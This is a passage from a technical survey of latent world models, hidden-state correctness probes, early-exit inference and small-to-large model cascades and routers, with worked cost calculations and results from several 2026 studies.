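Disagreement alone was best for both models, and distance alone was much worse. Both comparisons used the same task, so another way of combining the signals might work on other tasks. But anyone who adds a distance score would have to recheck it for each new model.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a further problem caused by predicting many steps ahead. They trained Dreamer's latent model on four simulated movement tasks, along with five extra predictors whose disagreement they could measure. They then used the model to predict 50 steps ahead from familiar and unfamiliar starting states, and ran the same actions in the simulator.

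Disagreement was high at first for the unfamiliar starting states but soon fell to the level of the familiar ones, while the actual error in the predicted body positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the imagined states drifting back to regions of the latent space that are common in the training data. The predictors make similar predictions there, although the real environment is by then in a different state. The model also overestimated rewards in these sequences, perhaps because the trained agent performs well in those regions.

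Vakalis found a similar drift towards the training data in PreJEPA, so the problem isn't unique to Dreamer. Measuring latent distance along the imagined sequence would probably not help, because the imagined states are close to the training data. New observations do help. When Berger and colleagues updated the model's latent state from a new image at each step, the error for unfamiliar starts was high at first but then fell, and the predicted rewards were accurate. An agent should therefore measure disagreement near the start of an imagined sequence and check its predictions against new observations.

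### Low prediction error and poor plans

A small prediction error doesn't always mean that a model will plan well, either. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) report the effect of removing the penalty that keeps LeWorldModel's latent states spread out. The model's error five steps ahead fell by four orders of magnitude, but it succeeded less often on every task. They also show how errors can mislead in models whose latent states haven't collapsed.

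A planner predicts the outcomes of many possible action sequences and picks those that end closest to a goal. Ranking the outcomes correctly by their distance to the goal matters more than predicting their exact positions. Suppose the goal is at 10 on a line, and two action sequences would actually lead to 1 and 2. A model that predicts 4 and 5 has an average squared error of 9, but it correctly ranks the second sequence as better. If a model instead predicts 1.6 and 1.4, its average squared error is 0.36, but the planner would pick the wrong sequence.

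Min and colleagues therefore split the error into a part shared by all action sequences from the same starting point and a part that differs between them. They tested four models on four tasks, with 300 action sequences from each of 256 starting points per task. The shared part was clearly larger in 14 of the 16 model-task combinations.

They then used the true outcomes to correct one part at a time. In six of those 14 combinations, correcting the differences gave a better ranking of the sequences and a better top 30 than correcting the shared part, even though it left more total error. No combination clearly showed the opposite. But in a separate test, where the simulator carried out actions chosen with LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part worked better on two tasks. Total error is therefore a poor guide to which mistakes affect decisions, but neither part is always more important.

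The reward loss can be misleading in the same way. Vakalis compared five published sizes of TD-MPC2 on a simulated cheetah-running task. All five had small errors in predicting rewards, between 0.03 and 0.09, but their returns fell as their errors in predicting task-relevant physical quantities rose, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The largest model had nearly the lowest reward error but the highest error on physical quantities, and its return collapsed. This is compatible with DeepMDP's theory, which requires both a small reward loss and a small transition loss, but five related models on one task are limited evidence.

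Even a measure of transition error over the whole latent state can miss a large error in one small component. In three versions of LeWorldModel, the predicted effect of an action pointed in nearly the same direction as the real effect, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89. But the component for running speed, a small part of the prediction and the part that mattered for the task, was almost unrelated to the real change and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

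Training directly against these errors has not yet solved the problem. Min and colleagues ran 72 training runs with six different objectives. On a task with a jointed arm, one objective reduced the error in the differences between action sequences by 8.4%, but the success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5.

### Distance to a goal

Many planners also substitute latent distance for value, treating states closer to the goal as better. DeepMDP's theorems do not justify this, because they guarantee only that states very close to the goal have values similar to the goal's, not that the nearer of two distant states is better.

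Min and colleagues tested this use of distance by replacing each predicted outcome with the encoding of the real one. For LeWorldModel on the arm task, this raised the rank correlation between latent distance to the goal and physical distance from 0.464 to 0.975, so prediction errors caused most of the mismatch there. On a block-moving task, the correlation stayed near zero for all five models tested even with the real outcomes, so the latent distance itself was uninformative.

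In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) measured how far ahead such distances are useful. They trained predictors on top of five pre-trained image and video networks, including V-JEPA 2 and its successor V-JEPA 2.1, and tested them on simulated robot tasks. The planner imagined K steps and scored each action sequence by how close it came to the target:

score = min over steps k from 1 to K of [1 − cos(ẑ_(t+k), z_target)]

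With five imagined steps, this score reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only when the target was at most five to ten steps away, depending on the network. The tasks took an expert 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger predicted more accurately, but the score was reliable only over the same range.

To test whether prediction errors caused the failures, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the world model with the simulator and measured the true distances of the robot's hand and the objects from their targets. Success still fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away, where the learned model succeeded 40% of the time. Reaching a goal often requires a detour, such as moving a gripper around an object before grasping it, and a short plan that only reduces distance cannot include one.

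The next table shows how often a planner based on V-JEPA 2.1 completed the sixteen main tasks.

| Planning method | Success |
|---|---|
| Five imagined steps, no new observations | 23% |
| Five imagined steps, new observation after each real step | 30% |
| Thirty imagined steps with observations, same computation | 47% |
| Thirty imagined steps with observations, six times the computation | 52% |
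| Five imagined steps with observations, intermediate targets five steps away | 76% |

The intermediate targets came from an expert's solution to the same episode, which a robot would not normally have. Models such as TD-MPC2, which learn to estimate the value of the state at the end of a short plan, may have a longer range, but the study did not test them.

Latent distance can still improve decisions within its range. Alrasheed and colleagues had a separate robot policy propose eight action sequences at each step and used the world model to choose the one that came closest to an intermediate target. The success rate rose from 65% to 77% on the main tasks and from 25% to 49% on close variants. On tasks with new objects or movements, the success rate stayed near zero with or without the world model, because the policy rarely proposed a useful action sequence.

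## Reading the signal before the forward pass is complete

Most of the hidden-state signals described so far come from a completed forward pass over a question, an answer or an observation. A signal meant to save computation should be available before the model has done most of that computation. Researchers use "early" for several different kinds of signal, which save different amounts of computation.

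### Three meanings of "early"

- **Before the main model runs.** A separate, smaller network reads the input, and a classifier uses that network's hidden states to predict how well the main model would do. *LLM Router* (2026) describes a system of this kind. When it chose among frontier models, running the small encoder added 0.76% to the cost and 0.79% to the response time.
- **Partway through the main model.** A probe reads the hidden state after, for example, layer 8 of 32, while the remaining layers have yet to run.
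- **After the prefill.** A probe reads the main model's hidden state before the model writes anything, as Di Cicco's probe for programming tasks does. *IntroLM* (2026) also uses a small model's prefill, to decide whether a larger model should answer.

The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) divides systems into those that choose a model before any output exists and those that choose afterwards. All three kinds of signal belong to the first group, but they require very different amounts of computation. A signal read at the end of the prefill is available only after the main model has completed a full forward pass over the prompt.

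The separate encoder takes the least compute when the main model is large. Its hidden states can indicate what kind of question is being asked and how the main model has done on similar ones, but because they come from a different network, they contain nothing the main model has computed about this particular question.

### What an early read costs

The probe itself costs almost nothing. A linear probe on a hidden state with 2,560 coordinates needs 2,560 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 5,000 operations. The model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 4 billion parameters processes a prompt of 3,000 tokens in about

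2 × (4 × 10^9) × 3,000 = 2.4 × 10^13 operations

This is 24 trillion operations, almost five billion times as many as the probe needs. It excludes the operations that compare tokens with each other, which increase with the length of the prompt. Almost all the computation needed for a signal is therefore in the layers that produce the hidden state.

Running the first 8 of 32 layers takes about a quarter of the prefill computation, or 6 trillion operations. Generating each token of the reply takes another 8 billion. The table shows how much of the total computation a system saves by abandoning an input at each point.

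| | Reply of 100 tokens | Reply of 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and full reply | 24.8 trillion operations | 104 trillion operations |
| Saved by stopping after layer 8 | 76% | 94% |
| Saved by stopping after the prefill | 3% | 77% |

Stopping partway through the layers matters most for long prompts with short answers, as in classification. When the reply is long, a probe that waits for the end of the prefill still avoids most of the computation. Counting operations understates this saving. Ahuja (2026) explains in *A Feasibility Condition for Confidence-Gated Tiered LLM Inference* that the hardware has to reread the model's weights for every token it generates, so memory speed limits generation, while a prefill handles many tokens at once.

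The benefit also depends on which model processes the input after the early read. If the small model continues, it resumes from layer 9, and the early read has added only the probe's 5,000 operations. If a different model takes over, it needs its own prefill, which takes 2,400 trillion operations for a model 100 times as large. Stopping the small model at layer 8 instead of layer 32 saves 18 trillion operations, less than 1% of that amount.

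A second prefill is unnecessary when the "stronger model" is the same model with time to reason. *ThinkJev* (2026) describes a system that first reads a quick decision from a Qwen3.5 model and lets the model think only if needed. The quick and slow prompts begin with the same tokens, so the system processes this shared part once. It reads the quick answer from a copy of the stored results and starts any reasoning from the original. It needs the copy because some layers of Qwen3.5 keep a running state that the software cannot rewind.

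### The layers at which correctness becomes readable

A probe at layer 8 is useful only if the signal is already present at that layer. Most of the evidence places the signal in the middle of the network or later. The performance of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' question-only probes levelled off around the middle. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that the best layer for predicting correctness was between 46% and 75% of the way through larger models, and at the very end in the small GPT-2 models. Probes had similar weights only when they came from the same stage of a network, so a probe trained on a late layer is unlikely to work on an early one.

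Liu and colleagues compared the layers of Qwen3.5 9B and found that layer 17 worked best. Their detector reads the question together with the finished answer, so it isn't an early signal. When they retrained it without the answer's tokens, the AUROC fell by only about 0.01 for answers the model gave from memory. The question's tokens therefore seem to have provided most of the information the detector used, although the measurements for those tokens still included how much the answer's tokens attended to them.

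In a related test, *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) used probes to check whether an agent's last action had worked. The models tested choose the agent's next step in a single forward pass, from a record of its earlier actions and a description of the current screen. Sometimes the record listed the action as successful although the screen showed no change. The researchers trained probes on every second layer and tested them on phone apps absent from the training data.

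In 32-layer models with 4 billion parameters, probes began to detect at around layer 16 whether the agent's action had worked, and they did best between 55% and 75% of the way through the layers. Their AUROC was 0.77 to 0.80 across three models, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for the models' own outputs and 0.59 for a classifier that used only the text. In the last layers, the agent's record increasingly outweighed the screen in the model's decision. A middle layer can therefore provide an earlier and better signal than the output. The study still ran the full forward pass because the system needed the model's decision as well as the probe's warning.

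These results are all for the best layer, but the savings depend on the first layer that is good enough. Reading the signal at 60% of the depth would save 40% of the prefill. For the 4-billion-parameter model above, that is 9.6 trillion operations, as many as it needs to write 1,200 tokens. Reading it at layer 8 would save almost twice as much, but none of these studies found that correctness could be read reliably that early.

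### Early exit

Early exit uses intermediate layers to produce the answer itself. Its designers attach output heads (small classifiers) at several layers and choose a threshold τ. The network runs to the first head and calculates the probabilities p_i there. If the largest is at least τ, the network returns that answer and stops. Otherwise it continues from the same hidden state to the next head:

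exit layer = the first layer with a head at which max p_i ≥ τ, or the last layer if there is none

Suppose a 32-layer network has exit heads at layers 8 and 16. If half of the inputs stop at layer 8 and a quarter at layer 16, the average input uses 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 16 + 0.25 × 32 = 16 layers. The exit layer resembles the prediction depth described earlier, but prediction depth is measured by comparing each layer's guess with the final answer. An early-exit rule has to estimate whether the answer has settled using only the layers already computed.

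BranchyNet, a 2016 design for image classifiers, added side branches to the network and stopped at a branch when the entropy of its probabilities was low. *Prior Activation Distribution (PAD)* (Meegahapola, Kaplan and colleagues, 2019) recorded each hidden unit's typical activation for each class, using only correctly classified training images, and assigned a new image to the class whose pattern it fitted best. This required no extra output head. In one example, the network classified a handwritten 9 as a 5 with a probability of 78%, while the hidden layer's pattern fitted 9 best. The paper also reported early evidence that the method could classify accurately without running the whole network.

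CALM (Confident Adaptive Language Modeling, 2022) applied early exit to text, deciding separately for each token when to stop. This creates a problem that image classifiers don't have. Each layer of a language model stores information about every token (its keys and values) that later tokens use at the same layer. If a token stops at layer 12 of 32, the remaining layers have nothing stored for it. CALM approximates the missing keys and values by assuming the remaining layers would have left the token's hidden state unchanged. Errors in these approximations can accumulate over a long reply.

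The size of the vocabulary is another obstacle. In Qwen3.5 4B, an output head has 248,320 × 2,560 weights, about 636 million, while each of the 32 layers has at most about 125 million. Calculating all the token probabilities at an intermediate layer therefore takes as much computation as running at least five more layers. Many designs avoid this by using a small controller to decide from the hidden state whether to run more layers.

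### Smaller savings in newer language models

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, estimated how much early exit could save without retraining. Their stopping rule used the similarity between each layer's logits and the final ones, which no real system has when deciding whether to stop. They chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while losing no more than about 5 points of accuracy.

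Even so, Llama 2 7B could skip only 4.7% of its layers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and 2.1% on GSM8K. Llama 3 8B, Llama 4 Scout and two Qwen models skipped less than 1% on both tests. GPT-OSS-20B skipped the most, at 7.3% and 4.5%. Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to newer training methods, which leave fewer redundant layers. In a model with public checkpoints, the middle layers became less like the final one as training went on. Larger models and those without instruction tuning had more potential for early exit.

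These figures are not a strict upper limit, because the rule requires the logits to be similar overall, while an early exit only needs the right token. Extra training of the intermediate heads can also help. Nor do the figures rule out an early correctness signal. A probe might detect at layer 16 that a question is about an obscure person and that the answer is likely to be wrong, long before the model's prediction settles on a name.

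### Whether hidden states help choose which layers to skip

Instead of stopping, a model can skip some layers and run the later ones. Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers*, tested whether hidden states help decide which layers to skip. They used OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and gave each layer a controller consisting of a single linear layer. For every generated token, the controller received the current hidden state and chose whether to run the next layer. Training minimized

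difference from the expected output + α × number of layers run

where a higher α penalizes computation more heavily. For comparison, they trained the same controllers with a constant input, a list of ones. These controllers could learn how often to skip each layer, but could not take the token into account.

Using hidden states gave no statistically significant advantage over a fixed skipping rate for each layer at any of the computing budgets tested. Glavas and colleagues conclude that hidden states are too complex for such simple controllers. The hidden states may still contain the relevant information, and the result comes from one small model and one dataset. But it shows why adaptive methods need to be compared with fixed ones, since a controller that reads hidden states can save computation without using the information in them.

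They also estimated the benefit of a perfect choice of depth for each whole reply, using an oracle that picked among versions of the model with 4, 8, 12 or 24 layers after seeing how well each had done. The oracle matched the full model's score with an average of 5.6 layers and chose the 4-layer version 69.6% of the time. Some of this advantage comes from picking the best of four attempts, which a real system couldn't do without generating them all. The result still suggests that choosing once per prompt could save more computation than choosing at every token if the prompt's hidden states predicted the right choice, which the experiment did not test.

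Later designs lose less accuracy. *Informed Routing in LLMs* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds a controller to each attention and feed-forward block, along with a tiny network that approximates the block's output. For each token, the controller selects either the real block or the approximation. The full Llama model averaged 72.8% on seven reasoning tests. Skipping a quarter of the computation reduced the average to 51.2%, while approximating that quarter reduced it to 64.6%. Further fine-tuning raised these averages to 60.4% and 66.2%.

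A method that permanently removes the same layers for every input scored 62.4% at this level of savings, better than adaptive skipping but worse than adaptive approximation. Adaptive approximation improves on skipping because it replaces the missing calculation with an estimate, so the improvement doesn't show that the controllers use the hidden states well. Showing that would require a constant-input comparison like the one Glavas and colleagues ran.

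### The Sirius-Tiamat test

Early exit should be most useful for a model that gives short answers to bounded questions. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, November 2026) tested it on Laya, a network with 421 million parameters and 28 layers. Laya reads a text, a question and a list of named options, and calculates a probability for each option in one forward pass. It doesn't generate text, so missing keys and values aren't a problem.

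The researchers attached Laya's existing output head after layer 20 without retraining it. If the highest probability reached a threshold, Laya stopped there. Otherwise, it ran the remaining eight layers. The researchers chose the threshold using 1,221 familiar items, which resembled Laya's fine-tuning data. They picked the value that used the fewest layers while changing at most 1% of the full model's decisions on those items. They then applied the same threshold to 273 items with an unfamiliar set of options and to 800 questions from public benchmarks. The table gives the average number of layers used and, in brackets, the share of decisions that changed.

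| Method | Familiar items | Unfamiliar options | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop at layer 22 | 22 (0.9%) | 22 (0.0%) | 22 (9.1%) |
| Always stop at layer 20 | 20 (2.5%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (24.2%) |
| Exit at layer 20 if confident | 23.0 (0.7%) | 28.0 (0.0%) | 28.0 (0.0%) |
| The same, with recalibrated probabilities | 20.4 (0.8%) | 21.3 (0.0%) | 26.3 (0.0%) |

The threshold for stopping early was a top probability of 0.36. On familiar items, the top probability at layer 20 averaged 0.36, so many items could stop. On the public benchmarks it averaged 0.27, and almost every question ran through all 28 layers. This failure was safe because no decisions changed, but the early exit saved almost no computation. Even on familiar items, it used more layers than always stopping at layer 22.

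The threshold is low because the probabilities at layer 20 are nearly equal. The head was trained on the output of layer 28, and at layer 20 it usually gives the right option only a slightly higher probability than the others. The number of options probably explains much of the failure on new data. Most of the familiar sets have three options, so nearly equal probabilities are about 0.33 each, just below the threshold. They are about 0.25 each with four options, and about 0.08 with the twelve options in the unfamiliar set.

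Khan and Tiwari corrected the scale by dividing the logits at layer 20 by a constant, the temperature, which they fitted on labelled familiar items. For a network cut off at this layer, the best temperature was about 0.09. If three options have logits of 0.1, 0 and 0, this correction raises the highest probability from 0.36 to 0.60. With a new threshold of 0.50, the network ran an average of 20.4 layers on familiar items, 1.6 (about 7%) fewer than if it always stopped at layer 22, not counting the compute needed to run the head at the exit. On the public benchmarks, most questions still did not exit early.

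Confidence at layer 20 was also a weak guide to which decisions the full model would change. It predicted disagreements between layer 20 and the full model with an AUROC of 0.64 on familiar items and 0.78 on the public benchmarks. The 0.64 is imprecise because only about 30 familiar items changed. The full model's margin between its top two options scored 0.90 on familiar items and 0.81 on the benchmarks, but it isn't available at the exit. Layer 20's confidence ranked items no worse on new data than on familiar data, so the problem was the threshold, which did not transfer. Some of the question-only probes had the same problem when researchers applied them to new topics.

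These AUROCs measure agreement with the full model, not correctness. The full model was right only 37% of the time on the public benchmarks, so an exit that matches its decisions would also be wrong most of the time. The signal also came from a head not trained for layer 20. A probe trained on that layer's hidden states to predict errors might do better, but the test didn't include one.

The right exit layer also varies between models. Across all test items, removing the top six layers changed 3.7% of Laya's decisions, but 21.4% of the decisions made by a similar model built on a different 22-layer network. Anyone who uses an intermediate layer would have to repeat the measurements for each model.

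### A model whose first layers are the cheap tier

Normally, a small model and a stronger one are separate networks, and the stronger one starts again from the prompt. Ahuja's November 2026 paper proposes training them as a single network. The first layers would run on the user's device and serve as the small model, and the whole network would serve as the strong one. An output head after the last on-device layer would produce an answer and a calibrated confidence. If the confidence was low, the device would send its hidden states to a datacentre, which would run the remaining layers.

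With a boundary after layer 8 of 32, an escalated prompt would need only the remaining 24 layers. But for a prompt of 3,000 tokens, with 2,560 two-byte coordinates per token, the hidden states take up about 15 megabytes, while the text takes up about 12 kilobytes. Ahuja therefore proposes a trained bottleneck that compresses the hidden states before they are sent. A further training objective would keep the first layers' calculations on the device, so that ordinary questions cause no network traffic.

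Ahuja has not built or tested this model, and describes it as a hypothesis. Calibrated early exits, compressed hidden states and calculations arranged by location already exist in separate systems, but the proposal depends on all three working together. Ahuja considers the compression the part most likely to fail, because the later layers would have to resume an unfinished calculation from an incomplete copy of it.

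It is also uncertain whether the first layers can support a useful answer and confidence estimate. Ahuja cites Wei and colleagues' finding that newer models leave little room for early exit, and proposes testing the first layers before training the full design. The test would compare an output head at the chosen layer with a small model's ordinary confidence scores, measuring the error rate for each on the questions it would answer without escalating. If the head were not clearly better, Ahuja would abandon the project.

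## When passing an input to a stronger model pays

Whether to pass an input from a small model to a large one depends on how much the large model would improve the answer and whether that improvement is worth the extra time and money. An accurate warning that the small model will probably fail is not enough to decide, because the large model may fail too.

### The escalation rule

Let p_S be the probability that the small model answers an input correctly, and p_L the same probability for the large model. Count each wrong answer as a loss of 1, and let c be the price of running the large model in the same unit. If an error costs a company $5 and a call to the large model costs $0.50, c is 0.1. Keeping the small model's answer has an expected loss of 1 − p_S. Escalating has an expected loss of 1 − p_L + c. Escalation is therefore better when

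p_L − p_S > c

and its net benefit is b = p_L − p_S − c.

Neither low confidence nor high difficulty is a sufficient reason to escalate. Suppose c is 0.1 and the small model has a 0.3 chance of solving an algebra problem that the large model solves with probability 0.9. The net benefit of escalating is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. For an obscure person's birth date, the small model's chance might be 0.1 and the large model's 0.12, which gives a net benefit of −0.08. The birth date is harder for both models, but only the algebra problem should go to the large model.

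Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that no other rule has a lower expected loss. They looked for the rule that makes the fewest errors while sending at most a fixed share of inputs to the large model. Under mild conditions, each such limit corresponds to some value of c, so the same rule also makes the fewest errors within that limit. They also showed that a wrong decision raises the expected loss by exactly the size of the net benefit. Escalating the birth date adds 0.08, while not escalating the algebra problem adds 0.5. Estimates of b can therefore be rough, as long as they have the right sign where b is large.

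The stronger system can also be a person, and the resources needed to use it can vary between inputs. Rayan and Tewari (2025), in *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, reduce these resources by handing over only part of an output. In one version, the expert supplies single tokens where the small model is uncertain. In another, the expert takes over partway through and finishes the output. On news summaries and on finding short routes through a set of cities, this gave a better balance of resource use and accuracy than handing over whole outputs. When the expert is a large language model, the savings are smaller than the number of tokens suggests, because the model still needs its own prefill.

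### When a confidence threshold is enough

Most cascades escalate whenever the small model's confidence is below a threshold, regardless of p_L. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that this is as good as the best rule if p_S and p_S − p_L rank inputs in the same order. The simplest such case is a large model that is equally reliable on every input. If p_L is always 0.95 and c is 0.1, the best rule is to escalate when p_S is below 0.85.

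*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold of this kind for an agent that works in steps:

threshold = q − γ/L + (T − t)·κ/L

Here q is the stronger model's reliability, γ the price of escalating, L the cost of an error, T − t the number of steps left and κ the small model's cost per step. With q = 0.95, γ = $0.50 and L = $5, the threshold is 0.85 when no steps are left. With ten steps left and κ = $0.02, it rises to 0.89, because escalating saves the cost of those steps.

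Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which confidence alone should be a poor guide to when to use the larger model. In the first, the small model classified all kinds of ImageNet photographs, while the large model was trained on every dog photograph but only a few percent of the others. A confidence threshold sent the large model many non-dog photographs, on which it was less accurate than the small model. In the second, the training images of some classes had random labels, so neither model could do better than chance on those classes and passing inputs to the larger one didn't help. In the third, some classes had only a tenth as many training images as the rest, and the larger model did better on these rare classes.

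Their remedy was a small network that uses the small model's output probabilities to estimate the benefit of escalating. They ran both models on labelled images and trained the network to predict 1 if only the large model was right, −1 if only the small one was right, and 0 otherwise. Rules of this kind beat the confidence threshold in all three situations, but they added little when the large model was an ordinary, generally better classifier. In one test, where the specialist had seen somewhat more photographs without dogs, the network learned its training set well but did not generalize. A probe on hidden states could be trained to predict the same target, with the same risk of overfitting.

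### Net benefit must change sign only once

A threshold on any confidence, difficulty or distance score only separates high scores from low ones, so it can match the best rule only if net benefit changes sign once as the score rises. The following invented example, with c = 0.1, does not meet this condition.

| Kind of question | p_S | p_L | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.08 |
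| Demanding | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Obscure | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.08 |

The net benefit of escalating is negative for the easiest questions, positive for the demanding ones, and negative again for the obscure ones, which are the most difficult. If the three kinds are equally common, the best threshold on difficulty escalates both the demanding and the obscure questions, for an average net benefit of (0.30 − 0.08)/3, or about 0.073 per question. Escalating only the demanding ones would give 0.100.

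de Pastor (2026), in *Paired Exact-Reset Evaluation of a Prediction-Derived Medium-to-Full World-Model Cascade*, gives a general lower bound on this kind of loss. Suppose that escalation gains at least some margin on one group of inputs and loses at least that margin on another, and that the losing group has the higher scores. Every rule that escalates high scores then loses at least the margin times the share of the smaller group. In the example, that is 0.08 × 1/3, or about 0.027, which is exactly the shortfall.

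Two thresholds would solve the problem here, by escalating only the middle range. Estimating the net benefit directly would solve it in general.

### The costs of cascades and routers

A cascade runs the small model on every input, while a router can send an input straight to the large model. For the table, we assume that the small model costs 1 per input, the large one costs 10, and 40% of inputs go to the large model.

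| Design | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large model for every input | 10 | 10 |
| Cascade | 1 + 0.4 × 10 | 5 |
| Router, with a negligible cost for its signal | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 | 4.6 |
| Router that reads the small model after a quarter of its work | 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 10 | 4.7 |
| Router that uses a separate network costing 0.25 | 0.25 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 | 4.85 |

In the fourth row, the 0.25 is wasted only on escalated inputs, because the small model resumes from the partial pass on the others, whereas a separate network's computation is wasted on every input.

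The cheapest router saves only 0.4 over the cascade because the small model costs so little. If the small model cost 5 instead of 1, the cascade would cost 9 and the router 7. A cascade also costs more than using the large model for everything once the escalated share exceeds 1 minus the small model's price divided by the large model's. That threshold is 90% at the prices in the table, but only 50% if the small model costs 5.

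A router decides before it has seen an answer, so its signal may be weaker than the cascade's. If the large model's cost of 10 corresponds to the earlier price of 0.1, the router's saving of 0.4 is worth 0.004 errors per input. The router therefore loses its advantage if its error rate is more than 0.4 percentage points above the cascade's. If the small model costs 5, this margin rises to 2 points.

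The price in the escalation rule also depends on whether the decision comes before or after the small model runs. A cascade runs the small model first, so escalating adds the large model's full cost of 10. A router decides before running either model, so choosing the large one adds only 9, because it avoids the small model's cost of 1.

De Pastor also derives when a cascade is better than using the large model for everything. The gain from not escalating the inputs it keeps must exceed the reduction in net benefit from running the first pass on all inputs. Suppose the cascade keeps 60% of inputs, and escalating them would have had an average net benefit of −0.05. Keeping them gains 0.03 per input, averaged over all inputs. If the first pass reduces net benefit by 0.01 per input, the cascade is ahead by 0.02. If the reduction is 0.05, the large model alone is better, even though every decision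 to keep an input was correct.

### Cascades of eight language models

In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) measured how much language models gain from cascades. The paper has two versions with different findings. The October 2026 version, subtitled *On the Depth of LLM Cascades*, is mainly about how many models a cascade needs. The earlier version, subtitled *A Decision-Theoretic Characterization of LLM Cascades*, also compares cascades with a router.

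The October experiments used eight models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and about 1,000 to 2,000 questions from each of five benchmarks: MMLU, TriviaQA, the harder levels of MATH, SimpleQA (short questions about obscure facts) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Bouchard compared nine scores for deciding when to pass a question to a stronger model. Five came from token probabilities, and four were classifiers or regressions trained on those probabilities or on embeddings of the question and answer. None used the answering model's own hidden states. Bouchard chose the models and thresholds on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, for 50 random splits and 500 budgets.

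Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model that fitted the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and added at most 0.43 points in the other 17.

Using two models helps partly because a cascade can use more of the budget. If the budget falls between the two models' prices, the cheaper model alone leaves some of it unspent, while a cascade can spend it by passing some questions to the stronger model. With the main score, the cascades spent more than the single models by 35% to 60% of the budget. Passing questions on at random would also have produced some of the gain.

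Bouchard therefore derived a formula for what the score itself adds. It gives the accuracy gained over random escalation, averaged over all escalation rates from 0% to 100%:

gain = a_S(1 − a_S)(A_S − ½) − a_L(1 − a_L)(A_L − ½)

The small and large models have accuracies a_S and a_L. A_S is the AUROC of the small model's confidence for predicting whether the small model is right, and A_L is the AUROC of the same confidence for predicting whether the large model is right. If a_S = 0.6, a_L = 0.8, A_S = 0.8 and A_L = 0.5, the gain is 0.24 × 0.3, or 7.2 points. If A_L is 0.7 instead, the gain drops to 4.0 points, because the large model is now also more likely to be wrong when the small model's confidence is low.

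In an extreme case, a confidence score that detects errors perfectly can be worse than random at choosing which questions to escalate. Suppose both models fail on 50% of questions, only the large one succeeds on 20%, and both succeed on 30%. A score that ranks these groups in that order, from least to most confident, has an AUROC of 1 for each model. But escalating the least confident half of the questions doesn't improve accuracy, because neither model can answer them, while escalating a random half improves it by 10 percentage points. Averaged over all escalation rates, accuracy is 2 points lower with the score than with random escalation.

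Real scores have a milder form of this problem. The next table, also from the October version, gives the AUROC of a score based on the entropy of the token probabilities. The middle column is the median over the eight models, and the last is the average over all pairs.

| Benchmark | Predicting whether the model is right | Predicting whether escalation would correct an error |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.771 | 0.715 |
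| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| MATH | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.475 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.774 | 0.558 |

On SimpleQA and LiveCodeBench, the score predicted errors fairly well but was close to guessing at identifying which errors a costlier model would correct. SimpleQA still had the largest gain over single models, 8.2 points. Much of that gain therefore probably came from using the budget more fully. Training a score to predict the difference in correctness between models, as Jitkrittum and colleagues did, helped little. The better of two such scores reached 0.53 on SimpleQA and 0.55 on LiveCodeBench.

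To test the explanation, Bouchard built artificial scores from the known right and wrong answers, all with an AUROC of about 0.9 for the model's own correctness. When the scores reflected only that model's correctness, a third model raised accuracy by 0.35 to 0.94 points on four of the five benchmarks. When they also reflected how many of the other models failed the question, the gains disappeared. In two-model cascades on SimpleQA, A_L rose from 0.61 to 0.81 while A_S stayed at 0.90, and the gain over random escalation fell from 3.5 to −1.6 points. Two probes with the same AUROC for errors can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for escalation.

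### A router that acts before any answer exists

The earlier version, whose abstract Bouchard published on the ICML 2026 site, reports that a simple router beat the best cascade on four of the five benchmarks. A separate, open-source network turned each question into an embedding, and a logistic regression for each model used it to estimate that model's chance of success. The table compares the router with the best two-model cascades. The last two columns give the cost saved, compared with the most accurate single model, when reaching 90% of that model's accuracy.

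| Benchmark | AUROC, cascade's signal | AUROC, router's signal | Saved by cascade | Saved by router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.714 | 0.657 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| TriviaQA | 0.746 | 0.490 | 74.5% | 59.9% |
| MATH | 0.647 | 0.715 | 79.5% | 81.2% |
| SimpleQA | 0.699 | 0.608 | 15.1% | 26.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.773 | 0.725 | 56.1% | 64.9% |

The claim of four wins is based on accuracy measured over the whole range of budgets, and by that measure MATH was practically a tie. The router's median accuracy advantage on the four benchmarks was between 0.2 and 1.8 points. On TriviaQA, the router was 3.2 points behind.

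On MMLU, SimpleQA and LiveCodeBench, the router did better than the cascade despite using a weaker signal. Bouchard's explanation is that the router saves the cost of running the small model on questions it sends elsewhere. In support of this, a cascade that used the router's signal did worse than the router on every benchmark except TriviaQA. But the router could also choose among more than two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that saving. On TriviaQA, the embeddings contained almost no information about success, and getting the small model's answer first was worth the cost.

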